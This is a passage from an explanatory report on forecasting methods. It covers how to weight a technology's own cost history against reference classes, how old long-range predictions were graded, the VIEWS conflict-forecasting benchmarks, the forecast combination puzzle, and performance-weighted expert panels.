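For solar panels in 2013, the price was $0.82 per watt of capacity, μ was −0.10, K was 0.15 and *m* was 33. These values all came from solar's own history. Only θ, which was 0.63, came from the whole set of 53 technologies.

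The central forecast for five years ahead is 0.82 × e^(−0.5), or $0.50. For the range, A is 13.8, the variance is 0.0225 × 13.8/1.397 = 0.223 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Two standard deviations correspond to multiplying or dividing the price by 2.57. The same calculation for ten years completes the table:

| Horizon | Central forecast | 95% range if θ = 0 | 95% range if θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
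| 5 years (2018) | $0.50 | $0.24 to $1.02 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 10 years (2023) | $0.30 | $0.10 to $0.89 | $0.07 to $1.29 |

Data from other technologies don't change the central forecast, but they widen the range considerably. Farmer and Lafond gave solar panels about a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With θ at 0, the chance would have been about 1.3%.

This amounts to an extreme weighting scheme. Solar's own record gets all the weight for drift and volatility, but affects θ only through its share in the common estimate. Solar's own estimate of θ was only 0.05, but Farmer and Lafond considered such estimates from short records too unreliable to use.

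### Checking the range

Solar's history alone could hardly show whether the range is the right width. It has 34 yearly prices, and the first forecast uses the first six, which leaves only two non-overlapping ten-year periods. A range meant to hold 95% of outcomes could contain the outcomes of both periods and still be far too narrow.

Farmer and Lafond therefore put the errors for all the technologies on a common scale, dividing each error by the technology's recent volatility and by the growth in error expected at that horizon. An error in forecasting the cost of milk, which hardly fluctuates, can then be compared with an error in forecasting the cost of DNA sequencing, which fluctuates widely. If the model is right, all the rescaled errors should follow the same known distribution.

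This test used only five yearly changes per forecast, which allowed 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The model with independent shocks clearly failed, predicting mean squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every horizon.

However, Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched these errors. Averaging the technologies' own estimates gave only 0.25, which the test rejected. The higher value may partly make up for other faults in the model, such as trends that change. It's a sensible correction if future forecasts go wrong for the same reasons, but its good fit isn't an out-of-sample result. A stricter test would estimate θ from half the technologies and check the forecast ranges on the other half.

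The 6,391 forecasts also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because forecasts from neighboring years share most of their data and most of the years they predict. By the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, only 26 of the 53 technologies have enough data for any ten-year forecast. Those 26 give 278 ten-year forecasts but only 44 non-overlapping decades.

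Technologies with long records also count for more, because they supply more of the forecasts. American milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of them. The choice between pooling cases and using equal weights therefore arises again, this time for forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight did not change their results much.

They dealt with the overlap by simulation. They generated artificial cost histories of the same lengths, hindcast them the same way, and measured how far the errors differed from the prediction by chance. But the procedure generates each technology's history separately, while real technologies share shocks. Much of the chemical data comes from a single book published in 1972, so those products' histories cover many of the same years.

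### Technologies that never got cheaper

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen significantly. The 13 include crude oil, corn and nuclear power, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test therefore covers only technologies already known to have improved. Solar panels were given a 5% chance of not getting cheaper by 2030, and that figure may be too low for a technology not known in advance to improve.

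Nagy and colleagues did not select for improvement in this way. Their set includes refined cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond dropped. Its cost was among the easiest to forecast, even though the trend was flat rather than falling.

Both sets still leave out products that never sold, because a technology needs years of published costs to enter either database and an invention that failed in the laboratory has none. Growth rates calculated only from surviving companies have the same problem, although a failed company at least leaves some accounts.

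### Models against experts

Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. That one case proves little about experts in general, but Meng and colleagues (2021) tested forecasts for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared actual costs in 2019 with forecasts that experts had given in various past years and with forecasts they generated from Moore's and Wright's laws.

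The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were closer too. The models' ranges may have contained the actual cost more often partly because they were wider. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges. But wider ranges don't explain why the models' central forecasts were closer.

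Almost all of Meng and colleagues' six technologies improved faster than every method predicted. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are closer to one large surprise than to six separate ones. In Farmer and Lafond's more varied set of 53 technologies, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast over long horizons. A general correction for pessimism would therefore have improved forecasts for the six technologies but probably worsened them for the 53.

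More recent comparisons also find pessimism about clean energy. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 dataset, describes many projections for solar power and batteries as still too high. pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries* reports on a study in which about half of the projections for 2050 were already level with current prices. A 2050 projection looks too high if the cost has already fallen below it, but nobody can show before 2050 that a projection is too low, so this kind of check finds mistakes in only one direction.

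Experts remain useful where there is no cost history to extrapolate. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the comparison by the research institute CMCC, notes that experts are often the only source for emerging technologies.

### Mixing a technology's trend with other trends

Nagy and colleagues compared rules for extending a trend, Farmer and Lafond tested the forecast range around a trend, and Meng and colleagues compared trend forecasts with experts' forecasts. None of these studies compared ways of weighting reference classes. Nagy and colleagues did combine each technology's own record with the average of the rest, but only to estimate the size of its forecast errors.

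The drift is an obvious candidate for such a mixture. Suppose a chemical has only five yearly changes in cost, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the changes are independent, its estimated drift has a standard error of 10/√5 = 4.5 points. The drifts of the improving chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's set have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Weighting by reliability would give the chemical's own trend

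3² / (3² + 4.5²) = 0.31

and the average trend of other chemicals 0.69. With 33 yearly changes, the chemical's own trend would get 0.75. This is Kahneman and Tversky's correction for a publisher's guess, with the technology's own trend in place of the guess.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of class. The median drift across all 53 technologies is about −0.07, while the drift for transistors is −0.50. Over ten years, the cost of a transistor would fall by half at the median drift, but by more than 99% on its own trend. Narrower classes can also mislead. Solar panels and nuclear power both generate electricity and emerged at about the same time, yet solar panels became over 2,000 times cheaper while nuclear power became more expensive.

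A hindcast that tests several mixtures of a technology's own trend and the record of many technologies could settle how much weight to give each. The existing databases would be enough for a first attempt, although the answer might depend heavily on the data on chemicals.

Sievert and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of class-based forecasting. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes their method. They asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much customization they need, then used the answers to assign the technology to a type. The forecast came from data on that type's learning rates, so the experts judged similarity but did not estimate the rate of progress.

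When Sievert and colleagues checked the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because wide ranges overlap easily and the check covered only three technologies. Their typology also dates from 2020, when the cost histories of solar and wind were already well known. The result doesn't show whether a technology's type predicts its costs better than its own trend does, or whether combining the two would predict better than either alone.

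Forecasters must also decide what counts as one technology. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 paper on electrolyzers, which use electricity to split water, shows that this choice can change a forecast even if the learning rate stays the same. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and one design goes from 1 to 8 units while all designs together go from 10 to 20. The design's cost falls 49% if it depends only on that design's production, which doubles three times, but 20% if it depends on the production of all designs, which doubles once.

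### Predictions of things that did not exist yet

A technology's cost series can begin only once there is something to price, so it can't be used to forecast whether the technology will be invented. The evidence on that question comes mostly from grading old predictions.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, graded predictions made at least ten years ahead in 16 reports, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s. A prediction counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, or six years either way for an event predicted 20 years ahead. If the prediction gave its own range of dates, the event had to fall inside it.

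Of the 435 predictions that Mullins could check, 152 came true on time, or 35%. Among technology predictions, 47 of 128 did, or 37%. Another 326 predictions were clear enough to assess but went unchecked for lack of time or reliable information. The overall success rate would have been 20% if all of those had failed and 63% if all had succeeded.

Vague wording made the grading harder. Mullins used a standard set of definitions, looked for two independent sources where possible, and rated how much interpretation each prediction needed. About 41% of the predictions needed at least a moderate amount. For example, a 1964 report predicted that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942, so the graders concluded that they had probably misunderstood the prediction.

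Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives another example, a 1964 forecast that there would be a central data storage facility with "wide access" by 1991. The forecast could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that commissioned Mullins's study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

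Mullins reports that every forecasting method beat a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. The statistical test doesn't support this, because it only checked whether each method did significantly worse than guessing. None did, but a method can pass that test without being better than a guess. Expert predictions, for example, succeeded in 10 of 58 cases, or 17%. The 21% also depends on assumptions about when events could have happened, and Open Philanthropy did not find this baseline convincing.

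Extrapolating numerical trends did much better, with 38 successes in 80 predictions. But nearly all the expert predictions came from the same 1964 report, while the trend predictions came from three others, including a UN report on urban population. The difference could come from the subjects the reports covered as much as from the methods. Few of these forecasters gave probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score or check their calibration.

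In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found significant effects for only two, the method and the time horizon. Mullins found no effect of horizon, but every prediction in that study had a horizon of at least ten years. Promising inventions also seem hard to spot early. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the technologies MIT's *Technology Review* picked as breakthroughs had a poor record.

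A technology's field may matter too. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel graded 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communication. Someone assessing a new prediction about computers could therefore start from either figure.

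Albright compared nine fields, so luck would have partly raised the success rate of the best one. If each field had about 11 predictions and a true success rate of 45%, the best field would still be expected to reach about 67%. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, so luck is less likely to explain the whole gap, although they could not explain the difference from their data.

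## Wars and political events: local history, world averages and mixtures of the two

As with the cost of a technology, anyone forecasting a war has to decide how to weight a country's own record against the records of other countries. Another difficulty is that wars and coups are so rare that a forecaster who says "no" for every country and every month is nearly always right.

### Sudan, Africa or the world

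Suppose the question is whether Sudan will have more than 10,000 conflict deaths in the next 12 months. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on a forecasting model, reports conflict deaths by country for August 2024 to July 2025. In that year 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one conflict death, and six had more than 10,000. Ukraine had the most, with 57,166, followed by Israel and Palestine (counted together) with 17,427 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 14,537. Sudan had 10,506, slightly more than Russia's 10,243 and Mexico's 10,029.

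| Reference class | Cases | Above 10,000 deaths | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan's own last year | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| African countries | 54 | 2 | 4% |
| All countries | about 192 | 6 | 3% |

Sudan's own record is a single case. The African class consists mostly of countries with far less violence, so 4% is much too low for a country already at war. A class of countries with similar institutions, such as military governments, would have the same problem unless it also accounted for the current war.

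One way to mix the local and world records is to treat the world's base rate *r* as if it were *m* extra years of Sudan's history. If Sudan exceeded the threshold in *x* of its last *n* years, the forecast is

(x + m × r) / (n + m)

Sudan's own record gets a weight of n/(n + m), which grows as the record lengthens. With one year of local history, the forecast is 52% if *m* is 1, 27% if *m* is 3 and 13% if *m* is 9. Only a backtest on many countries can show which value of *m* works best.

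The base rate also has to cover the same deaths as the question. According to ReliefWeb (2025), the Uppsala Conflict Data Program had recorded about 7,200 deaths in Sudan for 2025 when forecasts for 2026 were already out, well below the 10,506 for the year to July. The periods differ, and the definitions may too. Mexico's place in the list suggests that the larger figures include fighting between criminal groups, which many conflict forecasts leave out.

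### Why "no" scores so well

If 3% of countries exceed the threshold, answering "no" for every country gives a Brier score of 0.031, and answering 3% for every country gives 0.030. Both scores look excellent, even though each forecaster gives Sudan and Switzerland the same probability.

A skill score shows the improvement over a base-rate forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the scheme / Brier score of the base-rate forecast)

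A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the base-rate forecast has a skill of 0, and any forecast worse than the base rate has a negative skill. A scheme that scored 0.024 on these countries would have a skill of 0.2, which describes its advantage better than the 0.006 difference in scores does.

Skill scores for rare events are unstable, however. Changing the forecast for one of the six deadly conflicts from 10% to 90% would raise the skill score across all 192 countries by about 0.14, so a scheme can lead a ranking because it was right about one conflict.

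### The VIEWS benchmarks

The largest recent test of local history against world averages comes from VIEWS, a conflict early-warning system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 13 teams submitted 24 entries. The teams forecast monthly deaths in state-based conflicts, those in which a government is one of the parties. They could forecast for countries or for squares of land in Africa and the Middle East, each about 55 km across near the equator.

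For each month, the teams submitted up to 1,000 draws from a probability distribution of possible death tolls. A single best guess would have been of little use, because 87% of country-months had no deaths. When forecasting each year from 2018 to 2023, teams could use data only up to the previous October. In June 2024, they also submitted forecasts for the 12 months from July.

The organizers built four simple benchmarks for countries:

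- Always forecast zero deaths.
- Repeat the last observed month, with some random variation around it.
- Treat the country's own last 12 monthly death tolls as 12 equally likely outcomes.
- Draw outcomes at random from all countries over the past 240 months.

The third uses only local history, and the fourth gives every country nearly the same forecast.

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, the extension of the Brier score to quantities that would have suited Theising's company forecasts. Hegre and colleagues illustrate it with a forecast that gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. If nobody dies, the score is 0.1² × 101 = 1.01. If 101 people die, it is 0.9² × 101 = 81.81. Lower is better, and a forecast of exactly zero scores the number of deaths that occur. The average scores were:

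| Year | Own last 12 months | World, last 240 months | Always zero | Last month repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 14.48 | 23.58 | 24.13 | 20.17 |
| 2019 | 9.15 | 22.46 | 23.02 | 9.48 |
| 2020 | 21.34 | 31.42 | 32.04 | 23.70 |
| 2021 | 76.85 | 86.63 | 87.34 | 85.61 |
| 2022 | 124.00 | 120.25 | 120.97 | 131.02 |
| 2023 | 50.36 | 52.72 | 53.54 | 678.96 |
| Average | 49.36 | 56.17 | 56.84 | 158.16 |

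Overall, a country's own record predicted deaths 12% better than the world average did. The advantage ranged from 59% in 2019 to −3% in 2022, the only year the world average did better. The wars in Ukraine and Ethiopia produced most of that year's largest errors, and there was no sign of the coming war in Ukraine's death tolls up to October 2021. Because the score is measured in deaths, these few wars dominate the six-year average. Averaging the yearly percentages instead would double the advantage to 24%.

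The failure of the last-month benchmark in 2023 shows the danger of using too little local history. It projected each country's death toll from October 2022 over all of 2023, even where that month had been exceptionally deadly. Using 12 months instead of one reduced the error, although both benchmarks used only the country's own past.

None of the four mixes local and world history, but the score has a property that limits how badly a mixture could do. If the country's own record gets weight *w*, the mixture scores

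w × A + (1 − w) × B − w(1 − w) × D

Here A and B are the scores of the local and world forecasts, and D measures how far apart the two forecasts are. D is never negative, so an even mixture would have averaged 52.8 at worst. Adding a small share of world history would have improved on the local benchmark's 49.36 if D averaged more than 6.81, the gap between the two average scores. The organizers published their data and code, so anyone could calculate D, choose a weight using the earlier years and score it on the later ones.

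### How the entries did

Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, list the scores of 16 country-level entries for 2018–2023. Ten beat the world benchmark, six beat the benchmark based on the country's own last 12 months, and only two beat all four benchmarks on all three of the contest's scores. The second score rewarded giving a high probability to the correct range of deaths, and the third rewarded narrow 90% intervals that contained the outcome.

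ShapeFinder, the best entry on the main score, averaged 44.86, 9% better than the local benchmark. It looks for past stretches of conflict in which deaths rose and fell in a similar pattern. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) adapts it to small areas and uses the last 12 months as the pattern to match. This is a form of similarity weighting in which a computer, rather than an expert, assesses similarity.

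Randahl and Vegelius's own entry came second with 45.90. It sorts each country-month into one of four states (peace, escalation, war or de-escalation) based on whether anyone died in that month and the one before. Separate models then estimate how countries move between states and how many people die in each. Both top entries therefore use a country's recent past to find comparable cases, instead of assuming it will repeat itself. This may work better than giving local history a fixed weight against the world average, but the contest did not compare the two approaches directly.

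Fitting the local record more closely did not help. The team of Drauz and Becker also forecast from each country's conflict history, but optimized the procedure for each country and forecast horizon. It scored 54.52, worse than the fixed 12-month rule. The extra fitting may have picked up noise, as it did with Nordhaus's rule for technology costs. The organizers added the 12-month rule only after the contest had begun, on the advice of the scoring committee, and credited Drauz and Becker with the idea.

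Three entries scored above a million because they sometimes forecast absurd numbers of deaths. With equal weights, the worst of them alone would have raised the score of a combined forecast above 170,000. Hegre and colleagues planned to weight entries by the inverse of their scores in the test years, the simplest kind of performance weight. Applied to Randahl and Vegelius's list, this rule would give the ten best entries almost equal weights, between 8% and 10% each, and the three worst practically none.

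The live forecasts ranked the models differently from the 2018–2023 test. PRIO reported that by February 2025 the benchmark based on recent local history led the rankings for both countries and small areas. Randahl and Vegelius's model was second for countries, and one of Patrick Brandt's models was third. In the 2018–2023 test, that Brandt model had scored 132.05, far worse than always forecasting zero. Either the model suited the new period unusually well or a few months are too short to rank models reliably. The contest ended in 2025, and PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that VIEWS is now helping Canada's defense department run another, which should add more live forecasts.

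VIEWS's 2026 forecasts for the largest wars are below recent death tolls. ReliefWeb reports that the forecast for Ukraine was below the 59,600 deaths already recorded in 2025, partly because the model includes the possibility that the war ends. The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled in a month but was still below the country's 2025 total.

### Adding the neighbors

The organizers did test one mixture for small areas. It gave equal weight to all 108 monthly figures from the last 12 months in a square and its eight neighbors, so the square's own history counted for one-ninth. In the yearly results in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), adding the neighbors improved the main score in all six years, lowering the average from 0.51 to 0.45.

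A forecast of zero everywhere also averaged 0.45, because about 99.5% of the monthly figures were zero. The square's own history did better than the mixture on the interval score in four of the six years. The neighbors contain useful information, but nobody tested whether a square's own history should get one-ninth of the weight, half, or something in between.

Mittermaier and colleagues also tested whether regions should have their own models. They divided Africa and the Middle East into six regions according to where past violence had clustered, trained a separate model for each, and compared them with a single model for the whole area. The regional models did slightly worse every year, averaging 0.440 against the single model's 0.436. Each regional model had fewer cases of violence to learn from, and any benefit from those cases being more alike did not make up for that.

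A third version chose between regional and area-wide components in each region, according to how well they had done over the previous three years. It averaged 0.437, no improvement on the single model. Using one or two years gave worse results, and using five did no better than three. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that performance varied too much from year to year for a short record to be a good guide. Their models ranked first among the small-area entries in the live forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025.

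Past violence in the area supplies most of the predictive power in such models. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) used only past conflict patterns and reached an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.948 for an earlier full VIEWS system. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher forecast to a randomly chosen case with conflict than to a randomly chosen case without it. It measures only how cases are ranked, so a model could have a high AUC and still produce probabilities that are far too high.

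### Weights learned from past forecasts

Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2012), in *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*, tested performance weights on violent insurgencies in 29 countries around the Pacific and Indian Oceans. They fitted three models to data from 1999 to 2007, used 2008–09 to set the weights and kept 2010 for the test. Setting the weights on separate data prevents a model from getting a high weight by overfitting its training data.

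The first model used 27 measures from news reports. The second was deliberately crude and used population, economic growth, minorities at risk and a measure of how far a country's institutions fell between democracy and autocracy. The third, a mixed-effects model, combined differences between countries with changes within each country, so it already mixed local and wider evidence.

The procedure first recalibrates each model's probabilities to fit the outcomes of 2008–09. It then starts with provisional weights and divides the credit for each outcome among the models. If two equally weighted models gave an insurgency chances of 80% and 20%, the first gets 80% of the credit when the insurgency happens. Each model's new weight is its average share of the credit, and the procedure divides the credit again with the new weights until they settle.

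Insurgencies occurred in 57 of the 696 country-months in 2008–09, a base rate of 8.2%. They occurred in 35 of the 348 in 2010. Forecasting 8.2% for every case in 2010 would have scored 0.091, which provides a baseline for skill:

| Forecast | Weight | Brier score, 2010 | Approximate skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-effects model | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| News model | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Crude model | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.0 |
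| Weighted combination | | 0.04 | 0.6 |

Always saying "no" would have been right 89.9% of the time, but with a Brier score of 0.101 and a skill of about −0.1. The crude model did no better than the base rate, and the procedure correctly ignored it.

The mixed-effects model received most of the weight even though its Brier score was worse than the news model's. It ranked the cases very well but gave many of them probabilities that were too high, which recalibration could correct without changing the ranking. The combination's gain therefore came partly from correcting this model and partly from weighting all three.

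Montgomery and colleagues report that equal weights scored 0.052 in 2010. If so, a plain average beat every individual model, even though it included the crude one, and the learned weights improved on it by 0.012. But their other results for the plain average, 92.8% accuracy and 12.3% fewer errors than always saying "no", don't fit 2010. With that year's 35 insurgencies, 92.8% accuracy would mean 25 errors, 29% fewer than always saying "no". With the 57 insurgencies of 2008–09, it would mean 50 errors, which matches the reported 12.3% reduction.

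The equal-weight score probably comes from 2008–09, the years used to set the weights. The weighted combination also scored 0.04 in those years, but it had been fitted to them, so its advantage over equal weights has not clearly been shown out of sample. A fairer test would recalibrate all three models on 2008–09, average them equally and score the result on 2010. Even then, the 35 insurgency months could have come from as few as three countries with fighting all year.

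Their other two examples have similar limits. For nine American presidential elections from 1976 to 2008, the weighted combination had a typical error of 1.72 percentage points, compared with 2.27 for the best single models. Montgomery and colleagues list individual errors that allow a comparison with equal weights in two of those years. In 2004, the weighted forecast missed by 2.08 points, and a plain average would have missed by 2.24. In 2008, the plain average would have done better, missing by 0.37 points compared with 0.53 for the weighted forecast.

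The third example combined legal experts with a statistical model to predict 214 votes by Supreme Court justices. The experts scored 0.23, the model 0.29 and the combination 0.18. Justices voted to reverse the lower court about 71% of the time, so a constant forecast of 71% would have scored 0.21, better than either source alone but worse than the combination. The model gave only yes-or-no answers, which the Brier score penalizes heavily, so recalibration probably helped here too.

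### Forecasting tournaments

In tournaments, people choose and combine the base rates themselves. The questions are about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can remember the answer, which was a risk with Green and Armstrong's disguised conflicts.

In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module during four years of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. They randomly assigned forecasters to either the training, which took less than an hour, or a control group. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–11% better than the control group's. If the control group had scored 0.20, the trained group would have scored between 0.178 and 0.188.

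The module taught forecasters to find comparison classes, another name for reference classes, and also to update their estimates, look for better information, consider other perspectives and review their mistakes. Random assignment supports the conclusion that the module as a whole improved accuracy, but the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Two trained forecasters could also have given the same reference classes entirely different weights.

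In *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal About Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?*, Karvetski and colleagues (2021) used computational text analysis to measure, among other things, how often forecasters mentioned comparison classes in their written explanations. The best forecasters did so more often than others.

That association doesn't show that comparison classes caused the better forecasts, because skilled forecasters may also know more, spend longer on each question or explain themselves more fully. It's also hard to tell from the mention of a base rate how much it affected the forecast. A forecaster could write that coups occur in 2% of comparable countries each year and then forecast 2%, 10% or 40%.

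An experiment could isolate the effect of weighting by giving all forecasters the same base rates for a country, its region and the world. Researchers would randomly assign them to weight the rates equally, by a fixed similarity rule or as they saw fit, then compare their scores on the same questions. The first two methods can be applied without forecasters, so a tournament could score them alongside the human forecasts with almost no extra work.

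## Equal weights against earned weights: expert panels and time series

Few studies have compared ways of weighting the same set of reference classes, but researchers have been comparing ways of weighting forecasts from models and experts for more than fifty years. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) merged two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting each set by its past errors, and found that the merged forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. The same mathematics applies to reference classes because a base rate is also a forecast, but much of the evidence depends on a record of past errors, which reference classes usually lack.

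### The best weight for two sources

Suppose sources A and B forecast the same quantity, and neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and a correlation of ρ. If A gets weight *w* and B gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_B

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight for A:

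w* = (σ_B² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Two equally accurate sources should get equal weights. If their errors are uncorrelated, each source's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance. If the errors are highly correlated and A is much more accurate, A's weight w* can exceed 1 and B's weight is then negative, so a higher forecast from B lowers the combined forecast.

The denominator, D, is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Using a weight w other than w* adds (w − w*)² × D to the error variance.

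For example, suppose A's typical error is 10 percentage points and B's is 12, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Then D is 100 + 144 − 120 = 124, the best weight for A is 84/124 = 0.68, and the combined variance is 87.1. Equal weights give 91.0, so knowing the best weight would reduce the squared error by about 4%.

But a forecaster doesn't know the best weight and has to estimate it from past questions. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that if the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, its variance multiplied by D is added to the error. An estimate that is right on average therefore beats equal weights only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between w* and 0.5.

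With normally distributed errors and *n* independent past questions, the expected cost of estimating the weight is the best possible variance divided by n − 2. In the example, this gives:

| Weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Best weight, if known | 87.1 |
| Equal weights | 91.0 |
| Estimated from 5 past questions | 116.1 |
| Estimated from 10 | 98.0 |
| Estimated from 25 | 90.9 |
| Estimated from 100 | 88.0 |

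With ten past questions, the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.30, while the best weight is only 0.18 away from 0.5. About half the time, the estimate would be further from the best weight than 0.5 is. The forecaster needs 25 past questions for the estimated weight to do as well as equal weights.

Adding sources increases the error from estimating weights. With K sources and n past questions, there are K − 1 weights to estimate, and the expected increase in variance is (K − 1)/(n − K) of the best possible variance. For five sources and 25 past questions, that is 20%.

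### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists kept finding that plain averages of forecasts beat more sophisticated combinations. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributed it to errors in estimating the weights, and supported this explanation with a simulation and a re-examination of one of Stock and Watson's studies.

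Claeskens and colleagues repeated a similar simulation a million times, estimating the weight for two forecasts of an artificial time series from 30 observations. In one version, the best fixed weight would have given an error variance of about 1.30 and equal weights gave 1.31, but estimated weights gave 1.35. In another, one forecast was much more accurate, and estimated weights beat equal weights by about 16%. Whether to use earned weights therefore depends partly on how much the forecasts differ in accuracy.

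Estimation error can outweigh the benefit of better weights only if that benefit is fairly small. *From Many Models, One* (2025) cites work by Elliott and Liao showing that the benefit can be small even before accounting for estimation error, when forecast errors follow realistic patterns. Past errors can also be a poor guide to weights when conditions change. A model that did well during stable growth may deserve less weight in a recession.

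A test may also fail to detect a real improvement. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard tests of forecast accuracy can hardly distinguish combinations that use the same models with different weights. In the example with a best weight of 0.68, even a forecaster who knew that weight would need about 365 independent questions before the average gain over equal weights reached twice its standard error. Earned weights would start to outperform equal weights after 25 questions, long before a test could confirm the gain.

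Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlation between errors when estimating weights. In the example, this would give A a weight of 144/244 = 0.59 if the variances were known. The estimate is much less noisy, although 0.59 is not the best weight. With ten past questions, the expected squared error is roughly 90, slightly lower than with equal weights and much lower than the 98.0 from estimating the best weight directly.

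A forecaster could also move the estimated weight part of the way back to 0.5. With ten past questions, keeping 26% of its distance from 0.5 would reduce the expected squared error to 90.0. But the right share depends on the true best weight, so 26% is right only in this example. A backtest across many sets of sources could show how far to move weights in general.

Correlation still matters when deciding which sources to include. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. If source A has an error variance of 100, averaging it equally with an equally accurate source whose errors have a 0.9 correlation with A's lowers the variance only to 95. Averaging A equally with a source whose variance is 144 but whose errors are uncorrelated with A's lowers it to 61. For reference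 classes, this favors adding a class that is somewhat less similar to the question but contains different cases over adding another version of the class already in use.

### Expert panels that earn their weights

Some of the strongest evidence for earned weights comes from the classical model, Roger Cooke's method for combining expert judgments. The experts on each panel answer target questions about the unknown quantities the client needs. They also answer seed questions about quantities in the same field whose values the organizers know, or will soon learn, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

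The organizers score each expert's answers to the seed questions on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy is the p-value from a test of whether the true answers fall between the expert's percentiles as often as they should. With ten seed questions, about one answer should fall outside the expert's 90% ranges. A perfectly calibrated expert would see five or more fall outside only about once in 600 panels, so an expert with that result gets a very low accuracy score. Information is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, so it rewards both calibration and narrow ranges, whereas Theising's measure for company growth rewarded only calibration.

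Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 panels run between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weights scored better in 32 of them, but the comparison favors performance weights because the same seed questions were used to set and score them. Testing on the target questions would be better, but their answers are rarely available.

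Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation. They set the weights using 80% of a panel's seed questions, scored the combined forecasts on the other 20%, and averaged the scores over every possible split. A panel with ten seed questions would have 45 splits, each with eight questions for setting the weights and two for scoring. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels (p = 0.001).

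Earned weights won by giving narrower ranges. With 80% of the questions used to set the weights, they had 75% of the statistical accuracy of equal weights but about double the information. If one expert gives a range of 10–20 and another gives 40–50, an equal mixture stretches from 10 to 50, while a combination that puts nearly all the weight on one expert stays narrow. A client who would suffer badly if the true value fell outside the range might still prefer the wider one.

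The small test sets are a weakness. With two test questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time will still capture both answers a quarter of the time. Averaging over 45 splits helps, but the splits all reuse the same ten questions. However, Colson and Cooke counted each panel only once when calculating the p-value.

Using 80% of the questions to set the weights also favors performance weights. Earlier cross-validation had used every possible division of the questions, including divisions that left very few for setting the weights. Colson and Cooke argue that such small sets can't separate good experts from bad ones. The 80% split is reasonable, since a real panel would use all its seed questions, but the result applies only to panels with enough of them.

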